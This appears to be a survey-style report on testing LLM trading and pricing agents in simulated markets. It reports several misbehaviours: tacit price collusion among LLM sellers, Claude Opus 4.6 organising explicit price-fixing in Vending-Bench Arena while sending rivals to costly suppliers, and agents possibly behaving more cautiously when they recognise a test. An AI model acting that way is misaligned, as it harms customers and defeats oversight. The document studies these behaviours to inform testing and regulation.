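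Keppo and colleagues also conclude that collusion breaks down as more sellers enter. Their percentages overstate this decline because they compare prices in every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the table uses each market's own competitive price, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average above competitive |
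|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. With five sellers, prices never settled. The $1.51 figure is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so most of the five were charging more. The reported increase for five sellers was only 3%.

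The results for GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, are a further reason for caution. Two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, well above the monopoly price. A patient agent and a myopic one charged an average of $2.00, which was better for customers but still above the monopoly price. The mixed pair was probably better for the sellers too, since at those average prices the profit-gain index would be 0.96, compared with 0.14 for the two patient agents.

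### Markets with several models

Lee tested mixtures of models from different companies in a market with four sellers, where the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all cheap and running with little or no reasoning. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. The table shows eight of the combinations.

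| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

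The GPT sellers had the highest average price but the lowest index, so a regulator looking only for collusive profits would not have flagged their market. Their prices drifted upwards as they followed one another, and their notes hardly ever mentioned cooperation.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Which models were combined mattered more. Gemini always opened at $3.00, and markets that included it tended to settle at higher prices. The market with one seller of each model was much more competitive, but the evidence that mixing had an effect there is only moderate after accounting for the number of comparisons.

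In the mixed markets, the model that undercut earned more than the one that kept the price high. When Gemini and DeepSeek competed, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79, and DeepSeek took more of the profit. A court looking for the seller that gained most from the high price would therefore identify the one that had undercut.

Lee's data also cast doubt on punishment as the explanation. After round 30, Gemini sellers that were newly undercut by a rival lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. Many of these undercuts seem to have been only a cent or two, so the sellers might have reacted to larger ones. But if they would have tolerated larger ones too, their rivals were passing up profit. A seller that cut its price to $1.50 while the other three held the monopoly price would have raised its profit for the round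 by about 70%.

### The same model in a different set-up

Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm deploys a model can determine whether prices stay high, even when every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and chose one price every round could keep prices well above cost. Other agents saw a summary of past results and produced a set of probabilities every 25 or 50 rounds, which a program used to draw the prices. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

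The comparison shows that a tester has to examine the whole product, though not which feature matters most, because the set-ups differ in several ways at once. A regulator that approved a model and its instructions could still see high prices after a firm changed how often the model ran or what data it received.

When sellers used different set-ups, prices in some markets never settled. One agent set a high price, the other learned to charge slightly less, and the first then occasionally cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. Both could keep their prices above cost this way. If a tester forced one agent to undercut the other in such a market, the response would be hard to interpret, because undercutting is already part of the pattern.

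### When sellers can send messages

The sellers in these experiments could communicate only through their prices, but the models in Vending-Bench Arena can email one another. In this simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, several models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. In a February 2026 post about Claude Opus 4.6, Andon Labs reported that the model persuaded its three competitors to charge the same prices, including $2.50 for standard items. This was explicit price-fixing, which competition law treats much more severely than tacit collusion.

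The same model cooperated with competitors on prices but also sent them to expensive suppliers and kept its own good ones secret. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which is probably a stronger push than an ordinary firm would give. The post describes episodes from individual runs, so it is good evidence that a capable model can organise a cartel but weak evidence of how often one would. A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation.

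Messages between agents make some collusion easier to detect because they leave a written record. They also make it easier for agents to agree on a price and state the consequences of breaking the agreement. If the deployed agents will be able to communicate, testers should therefore retest with messages any market that stayed competitive without them.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude, but the results vary widely. When Keppo and colleagues gave two patient GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. At that price each seller would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would accept the remedy. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that a warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 agents reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Lee describes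 another 2026 study in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. A prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion there, but outside enforcement did.

Garra also tested two remedies that don't rely on the agents to obey. The first reduced each seller's profit by the damages it could expect to owe for the harm its high prices caused. This brought prices close to the competitive level, and they no longer differed clearly between the two versions of the instructions from the GPT-4 experiment. At the monopoly price in the two-seller market, each seller overcharges its customers by about $16.50 a round and gains $11.46, so expected damages must exceed 69% of the overcharge to make collusion unprofitable. If a court catches one case in five, it has to award about three and a half times the overcharge. It also has to know the competitive price, which is easy to calculate in a simulation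 but usually disputed in a real case.

The second remedy added a third seller that set its prices at random. It had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market with such a seller. It is useful for testing how much the agents depend on a predictable rival, but in a real market somebody would have to pay for a seller that priced at random. Without any remedy, these agents were less collusive than GPT-4. Their prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version of the instructions and 29% with the second.

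Hiding competitors' past prices is another option, given the results with unequal information. But customers and their purchasing agents need to see prices to compare them, and sellers can usually see whatever their customers can. A marketplace could instead send more customers to sellers that cut their prices, which makes undercutting more rewarding. Keppo and colleagues cite earlier research in which this destabilised collusion among Q-learning sellers. Purchasing agents that compare every offer might have a similar effect, but those that accept the first proposal would not.

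### Speculators that trade too little

Traders with the same private information face a problem much like that of competing sellers. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth £1.20 more than its price. Each share they buy raises the price by 1p, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys 40 shares, the price rises by 80p and each earns £16. If they hold back and buy 30 each, the price rises by 60p and each earns £18. Either could earn £20.25 in one round by buying 45 while the other bought 30, so they need some way to discourage this.

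Investors who sell to the two speculators receive 60p more than the old price instead of 80p. The market price also becomes less accurate, ending 60p below the share's true value instead of 40p. Yet a test of either speculator on its own would show higher profits and smaller orders, which both look like good conduct.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2024) simulates a market with Q-learning speculators. Without communicating, the speculators earned more than they would have in competition, and they did so in two ways. The first occurred when there was little random trading. An unusually large price movement then signaled that one speculator had traded too much, and the others punished that speculator by trading aggressively for a while.

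When there was a lot of random trading, the speculators could no longer tell from the price who had stopped holding back, so punishment could not work. They still held back because of a learning error, and they all profited from it because they all made it. When aggressive trading lost money through bad luck, they stopped trying it, much like the Q-learning investors that left a strong fund after a few bad results.

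A tester can distinguish collusion sustained by punishment from collusion caused by a learning error by forcing one speculator to place an unusually large order and checking whether the others punish it by trading more in the following rounds. More exploration during training should reduce collusion caused by the learning error, but it may not help when punishment sustains the collusion. Making individual trades harder to identify could weaken punishment without correcting the learning error.

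These results are strong evidence that simple learning agents can collude in a simulated market, but much weaker evidence about language models that trade. An LLM agent doesn't learn its order sizes through many thousands of rounds of trial and error, so it may not make the same learning error. However, its training data may include text about price wars and market impact, and two copies of it might limit their orders from the first day, much as the GPT-4 sellers held back from cutting prices.

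## What a market simulation can and cannot validate

Speculators can learn to collude in a simulated market, but we can't infer from that alone whether AI traders would collude on a real exchange. Drawing conclusions about a real market requires three separate tasks. Verification means checking that the code does what its designer intended. Calibration means choosing the simulation's parameters so that its output matches measured data. Validation means showing that the simulation is accurate enough for a stated use.

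Verification can be harder than it sounds. In *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, Platt and Gebbie (2016) rebuilt the model from *Rock around the Clock* (2014), in which fast and slow traders share an order book. With the original parameter values, the slow traders' orders were typically for less than one share. The fast traders' order sizes were random whole numbers whose average depended on the size of the slow traders' orders, so most of the fast traders' orders were for zero shares. Platt and Gebbie had to change the order-size rule to make the fast traders trade.

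Testers also need to check that an agent's code matches its published description. Wang and Saxena found that the released code of QuantAgent, a published trading agent, contained neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that its paper describes. A tester who built the agent from the paper would be testing a different agent from the one people can download.

To calibrate a simulation, researchers often use the method of simulated moments. They pick several statistics, such as the variance of price changes, and measure each one in real data. They then search for the parameters θ that minimise the gap between simulation and data, which in its simplest form is

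J(θ) = Σₖ wₖ [mₖ(θ) − m̂ₖ]²,

where m̂ₖ is the measured value of statistic k, mₖ(θ) is its average value in the simulation, and the weight wₖ is larger for statistics that the data measure precisely.

Whether a market simulation is valid depends on its use. The market built by Ross and colleagues may be accurate enough for comparing language models, but calibration could not make it suitable for finding how many agents would be dangerous, because the number of agents cancels out of its price formula.

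### The evidence each claim needs

Some claims about real markets need much more evidence than others.

| Claim | What a tester needs to support it |
|---|---|
| A failure is possible | Correct code, and agents that behave as real ones do |
| One design does better than another | The same ranking in every plausible version of the market |
| A failure starts near some number of agents | Market depth, order sizes and decision speeds that match the real market |
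| A failure will occur at a given rate | All of the above, the frequency of the events that trigger it, and real failures to compare with |

A single run can refute the claim that a failure is impossible. Wang and Saxena's crashes, which were set off by a fake headline, nearly meet the conditions for this. The study measured how current models respond to the headline, and the crashes otherwise depend on prices falling when sellers outnumber buyers, which happens in every stock market.

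A tester comparing designs can tolerate some inaccuracy, because the better design may still rank higher even if every simulated fall is too deep. In all 15 versions of Wang and Saxena's market, the automatic halt and hard limits together kept the average fall within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents.

But a ranking can depend on an assumption that the tester never varied. In Wang and Saxena's market, giving the agents different decision cycles made crashes rarer. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2015 model by Bookstaber and colleagues in which differences in traders' decision cycles made extreme price movements more likely. The results probably conflict because Wang and Saxena's value traders are always ready to buy, so spreading out the sales always helps. If buyers also act at different speeds, some sales will arrive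 when few buyers are present. Anyone recommending varied decision cycles should first test them in a market where the buyers' timing varies too.

The number of agents needed for a crash is more sensitive to the simulation's settings. After the fake headline, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed Wang and Saxena's standard market in 93% of runs. They never crashed it when the value traders bought twice as many shares or when the headline reached only half the agents.

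Wang and Saxena also made the market two, five and ten times as deep and increased the number of agents in proportion, so 200 and 300 agents in the standard market became 1,000 and 1,500 in the market five times as deep. Across the three depths, the equivalent of 200 agents caused a crash in at most 24% of runs, while the equivalent of 300 did so in at least 96%. The simulation therefore supports a threshold relative to market depth much better than it supports a fixed number of agents. To apply the threshold to a real share, a tester would have to measure how far a sale of known size moves its price, preferably on a day when buyers are scarce.

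The rate of failure in a real market is the hardest claim to support. If events of type s happen fₛ times a year and each causes a crash with probability cₛ, the expected number of crashes a year is

Σₛ fₛcₛ.

A simulation can at best estimate cₛ, the probability of a crash once scenario s occurs. It can't determine how often s occurs. Suppose it correctly gives a 30% chance of a crash after a convincing fake headline. If such headlines appear once every two years, the market can expect 0.15 crashes a year, and if they appear ten times a year, it can expect three.

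The 17.6% crash rate in the Bitcoin simulation by Pham and colleagues does not describe ordinary trading. Each run started from the conditions of one of 66 real episodes between June 2020 and December 2024, which they chose because the price fell sharply. The definitions also differ, since the real episodes were falls of more than 3% within five minutes, while a simulated crash was a fall of 1.93% within one second. Pham and colleagues limit their causal claims to what happens inside the simulator.

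### Stylised facts

Researchers usually validate a simulated market by checking that it reproduces stylised facts, which are statistical patterns found in the price records of many markets. The best-known are:

- **Fat tails.** Very large price changes are far more common than under a normal distribution, which would produce a daily change of five standard deviations about once in 7,000 years.
- **Volatility clustering.** Large price changes tend to follow other large changes, whether up or down.
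- **Little autocorrelation.** The direction of one price change hardly helps to predict the direction of the next.

Very different models can reproduce the same stylised facts. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) lists models whose traders have rational expectations, make random offers or switch between strategies, and adds neural networks trained to trade like particular types of investor. A match is therefore weak evidence that any one model has the right mechanism. If 95% of models with the right mechanism reproduce the stylised facts, and 90% of models with the wrong one do too, a match should raise a researcher's confidence that a model has the right mechanism from 50% to only about 51%.

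*Stylized Facts and Agent-Based Modeling* (Cramer and Trimborn, 2019) describes the purpose of agent-based market models as reproducing stylised facts, the statistical patterns observed in real markets, and identifying sufficient conditions for them. A sufficient condition is one way to produce a pattern, but real markets may produce it in another. Yet according to *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (2019), the vast majority of studies seldom go beyond reproducing stylised facts when they validate a model.

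The check is still useful for rejecting models. For example, a simulated market whose price changes follow a normal distribution would be poorly suited to studying crashes.

Calibration can fail even when the match is good, because different parameters may produce the same prices. In the earlier worked example, where agents sold 30 shares for every 1% fall, the size of the final fall depended only on the feedback g, which is the number of agents times 30 times the price impact of one share. Suppose price records show that g is 0.6. Both of these markets fit:

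| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 200 | 100 |
| Fall per share sold | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| Final fall after a 1% shock | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Final fall after 50 more agents join | 4% | 10% |

A tester cannot use past prices to determine which simulated market matches the real one, even though new agents would be much more dangerous in some of these markets than in others. Counting the agents in the real market would determine which simulation matches it.

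Platt and Gebbie ran into this problem when they calibrated the model with fast and slow traders to records of a share listed in Johannesburg. A follow-up study, *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), reports that the model reproduced the stylised facts but the calibration could not pin down its parameters. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) points out that if several combinations of parameters fit equally well, a researcher who changes one parameter can't be confident that the real market would respond as the model does.

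Data on individual traders can narrow the choice of model. *Comparing Actual and Simulated HFT Traders' Behavior for Agent Design* (2020) compares simulated market makers with a group of real ones identified from trading data. This is a more demanding check than comparing prices, because a model can reproduce prices accurately even if its traders behave unlike any in the real market.

### Random traders and efficient markets

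Even a perfect market outcome may reveal little about the agents. In a 1993 study, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders in an auction market with programs that made random offers, with no memory or forecasts. Their only rule was not to trade at a loss, so a buyer could not bid more than the item was worth to it and a seller could not accept less than its cost. The programs captured almost all the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did, and prices tended to move towards equilibrium during each trading period.

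A small example shows how this can happen. A seller has an item that costs it £2. Buyer A values the item at £10 and buyer B at £4. In each round, the seller asks a random price between £2 and £10, and each buyer bids a random amount between zero and its valuation, with every amount equally likely. The higher bidder gets the item and pays its bid if that bid is at least the asking price. Otherwise, there is another round.

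Buyer A wins 95% of the time. The gain from trade is £8 when A wins and £2 when B wins, so the average is £7.70, or 96% of the £8 maximum. The average is this high, even though none of the traders is pursuing a goal, because B can never bid more than £4.

The result is much worse for A's owner. When A wins, it pays £7.38 on average. An agent that bid £4.01 in every round would always outbid B and would eventually get the item at that price. A tester who looked only at total welfare would score the random agent at 96% and miss that it overpays by more than £3 per purchase.

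Testers can check whether a market's total welfare comes from its agents or its rules by running the same market with random traders. If welfare hardly changes, it comes mainly from the rules, and the tester needs another measure, such as each principal's loss, to judge the agents. This comparison matters most in auctions like Gode and Sunder's. Random choices would do badly in a marketplace where a purchasing agent first has to find a seller that offers what the customer wants.

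### Reconstructing the crash of 2010

The Flash Crash of May 2010 is a natural test for market simulations because investigators published detailed data on who traded. *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) used real participation rates to build a market of traders that follow simple rules and make no forecasts. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) adapted this model and embedded it in a larger one, in which losses can spread between funds that own the same assets.

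| Feature of Paulin and colleagues' model | Source |
|---|---|
| Number, speed and inventory limits of each type of trader | The earlier model, calibrated to data from the 2010 crash |
| The large seller's limit of 9% of recent volume | Reports on the actual sale |
| The large seller's order rate, one every ten seconds on average | The modellers' choice, based on simulated crashes |
| How far small traders' offers can be from the best price | The modellers' choice, to improve the match with real order books |

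The order rate is the weakest point because Paulin and colleagues had no data to calibrate it. They tried 77 combinations of order rate and volume limit, running each 100 times, and found that whether a crash occurred depended critically on both. They chose an order rate that seemed reasonable given how often the simulated market crashed. The simulated crash is therefore weak evidence that the real sale caused the real crash, but it does show that such a sale could have been enough to cause one in a market with traders of these types and speeds.

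The model reproduces both the stylised facts and the fall and recovery. But in Paulin and colleagues' example, the crash comes about 33 minutes after the selling starts, compared with about 13 minutes in 2010. The model also leaves out the long period of volatility that followed the real crash, because its traders do not remember what has just happened. It is therefore unsuitable for testing whether buyers would regain their confidence after a halt.

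Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, in *High-frequency financial market simulation and flash crash scenarios analysis*, simulated the same futures market and used machine learning to speed up calibration. For the day of the crash, they calibrated the model only to data from 8:00 to 12:30, before prices collapsed, so they could not tune the parameters to the crash itself. But data from calm trading contains little information about how traders behave in a panic, so the modellers had to supply that behaviour themselves. For example, their market makers sell once they hold too much and then stop trading for a while. The size of the simulated crash depended strongly on the market makers' inventory limit, how often long-term investors traded, and the seller's share of volume.

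These reconstructions don't settle the main dispute over what caused the 2010 flash crash. Paulin and colleagues put the large sale into the model as the shock, so the model can't show whether the market would have crashed without it or how much the spoofer's orders contributed. To test those explanations against each other, researchers would have to simulate each one and find a measurement that differs between the simulations.

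### Language models that remember, recognise and change

Unlike a trader that follows simple rules, an LLM trader may remember the event that a tester is replaying. Wang and Saxena showed three models the false tweet from April 2013 about explosions at the White House. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and in 96% when they changed the name to "the President".

In 98 of the 116 cases in which Gemini did not sell, its reply mentioned the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax. This is strong evidence that the model had memorized the event, though Obama's name may also have made the story less believable because he is no longer in office. A tester who used only the original wording might have concluded that Gemini resists fake news.

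Memory can distort backtests in the same way, since a model trained on accounts of a crash may have learned that prices recovered. For 50 of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined, developers reported using earlier data for development and later data for testing. This precaution fails if the model's training text covers the later period. Testers can use events from after the model's training, or change names and dates and check whether the model's decisions change.

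An agent may also recognise that it is in a test and behave more cautiously than it would with real money. Suppose an agent sells on unconfirmed news 50% of the time in real trading but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the tester will measure a rate of 10%. The agent could recognise a test from details such as a share worth exactly $100, or a market with one headline and no other news.

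In Wang and Saxena's comparison with live model calls, the live model and the stand-in produced the same crash rate, even though the live model received prices that its own agents had already moved. This is good evidence that the stand-in reproduces the model's behaviour in the simulation, but the model could have recognised both versions as artificial. A better check would compare the model's simulated decisions with those of deployed agents in similar situations. Without records of deployed agents' decisions, a tester can remove the most obvious clues that the market is simulated, one by one. The earlier results are suspect if the model's decisions change, but even if they don't, the model may still be recognising every version as artificial.

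Small changes to a prompt can reverse a result. Wang and Saxena added a sentence to each agent's prompt that described it as one of five types of investor, such as a buy-and-hold saver or a momentum trader, who buys when prices rise and sells when they fall. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the fake headline then caused a crash in 4% of runs, compared with 92% when all the agents had the same prompt. But the change made crashes more likely with OpenAI's model. Under the original prompt, its agents did not react to price changes, and a sale of 120,000 shares never caused a crash. With 400 agents of mixed types, the same sale caused a crash in every run, because the momentum traders sold as the price fell.

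A tester can't declare a model safe or unsafe without stating the instructions it was given. Customers will write their own instructions, so a realistic test needs a sample of those.

A result can also go out of date when a supplier updates its model. In the Bazaar pricing benchmark, for example, a new version of Claude did much worse than its predecessor. A stand-in makes such changes easy to miss because it keeps giving the old model's answers. Repeating Wang and Saxena's questions takes only 324 calls, but with nine answers per situation, it will detect only large changes. Suppose the old version never sold in some situation and the new one sells in three of its nine answers. Even if the model's behavior had not changed, three sales among the 18 answers would all come from the new version about 10% of the time. A tester should therefore ask more often about the situations that matter most,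 such as a falling price and an existing loss.

### Simulated customers

In tests of purchasing agents and shopping assistants, language models often play the customers as well. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) checked how well they do this. Forty people each completed two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers then gave an LLM agent each person's background and had it repeat the tasks.

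The simulated customers matched the real ones on whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9. This score combines the share of simulated purchases that matched a real purchase with the share of real purchases that the simulation reproduced. A high score can be easy to reach if most people buy. If real customers had bought in 82% of sessions, simulated customers that always bought would also have scored 0.9.

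Only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. Their conversations with the assistant also soon diverged, and the simulated customers often explored a wider range of products than the people did. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a person who repeated the task a month later might not choose the same product either. Sun and colleagues would need to have people repeat the task to find out how much of the difference this explains.

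In a market simulation, matching each person's choices matters less than matching the overall pattern of purchases. If simulated customers chose different products from their human counterparts but, as a group, bought each product as often as people do, sellers would face the same demand. If they spread their purchases more widely than people do, the simulation will understate how much business goes to the most popular sellers. Testers could then also draw the wrong conclusion about whether a purchasing agent makes a market more concentrated. They can check for this problem by comparing the simulated sellers' market shares with real sales figures.

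Testers can answer some questions without real customers. To find out whether a planted instruction can redirect a payment, they need only a clear request and a known right answer. But to estimate how much money shoppers would lose, testers need to know what real shoppers ask for and how often they check their agents' choices.

### Central banks and Project Logos

Central banks have used agent-based models for two decades, and financial stability became the main topic after the 2007–09 crisis. Borsos and colleagues, several of whom work at central banks, describe these models as complements to other tools. Many of the studies they review compare policies. In a 2018 Bank of England model, faster high-frequency trading led to more flash crashes, while trading pauses made them smaller and rarer. In an Austrian central bank model, a transaction tax led to fewer crashes but more everyday volatility.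 Results from another Bank of England model suggest that bond funds could soften a shock by paying departing investors over a longer period.

These comparisons need less precision than a forecast of how often crashes will occur, but they still depend on the models' assumptions about behaviour. This is a particular problem for LLM agents because nobody has observed them through many crises.

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) aims to fill part of this gap. BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, provides services to central banks and is running the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They plan to build a simulated market in which LLM agents manage investment portfolios and to compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. A poster for BIS's *Project Logos* sets out five aims:

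1. Observe how LLM agents behave in conditions like those of a market.
2. Compare them with rule-based agents.
3. Identify what makes their decisions similar.
4. Examine whether they amplify price movements under stress and uncertainty.
5. Explore interventions that could change their behaviour.

On 4 June 2026, BIS described the project as ongoing, with a proof of concept and a report to come, and gave no results.

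The project seems well suited to finding out which features of an agent lead to similar portfolios, because the researchers can change one feature at a time. It will be harder to show that portfolios would be as similar among real investors, who give their agents different instructions and can overrule them. Central banks could check whether real accounts run by LLM agents hold portfolios as similar as the simulated ones, because regulators can often obtain detailed trading records that outside researchers can't.

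A simulation of how managers divide their money between assets may reveal that many of them hold the same investments, but it can't show how an order book would behave if they all sold within four minutes unless it also models trading at that speed.

### Hypotheses or safeguards

On a strict view, a market simulation can only generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to test on real data. The difficulties with stylised facts and calibration support this view, and using simulations this way can work well. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) used a simulation to look for signs in the order book that a flash crash was coming. They then confirmed their findings in real futures order data that identified the traders, and concluded that such data could give about one minute's warning.

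The data needed to require this for every safeguard may not exist until after the damage has occurred, but a firm has to set limits on its agents before it releases them.

That decision often needs less evidence than a forecast does. Let p be the yearly chance of a crash that a halt would prevent, L the loss it would avoid and c its yearly cost in unnecessary interruptions. The halt is worth having if

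p > c/L.

If interruptions cost customers £10,000 a year and a crash would cost them £2 million, the halt pays for itself when the chance of a crash exceeds 0.5% a year. The firm needs good reason to believe that the chance is above 0.5% and that the halt would work, but it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 2% or 20%. A simulation can help the firm judge whether the halt would work by testing it under many different assumptions.

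This argument could justify too many safeguards if firms applied it to every failure they could imagine. Safeguards can also cause failures, as when traders expect a halt and rush to sell before it starts. Each safeguard therefore needs testing in the same simulated market. Some will fail, as stop-loss orders did in Wang and Saxena's simulation. That finding is a good reason not to give hundreds of similar agents the same stop-loss, even if the simulated price falls are much deeper than real ones would be.

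A simulation gives much weaker support for removing a safeguard or launching agents without one. The simulated market may stay calm in every run because the agents are safe, or because the simulation leaves out the buyers who would panic, the attackers who would adapt, or the prompts that customers would write. Running the same simulation more times doesn't help determine which explanation is right.

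A firm can use a limited launch to start checking a simulation's estimate of how many trading agents it would take to cause a crash. Before the launch, the firm can record what the simulation predicts for ordinary days, such as the share of its agents' orders that will arrive in the busiest minute after a news story. If the simulation predicts 20% and the real figure is 40%, the agents are acting more in unison than they did in the simulation. A crash would then probably take fewer agents than estimated, and the firm can correct the estimate before it adds more customers.
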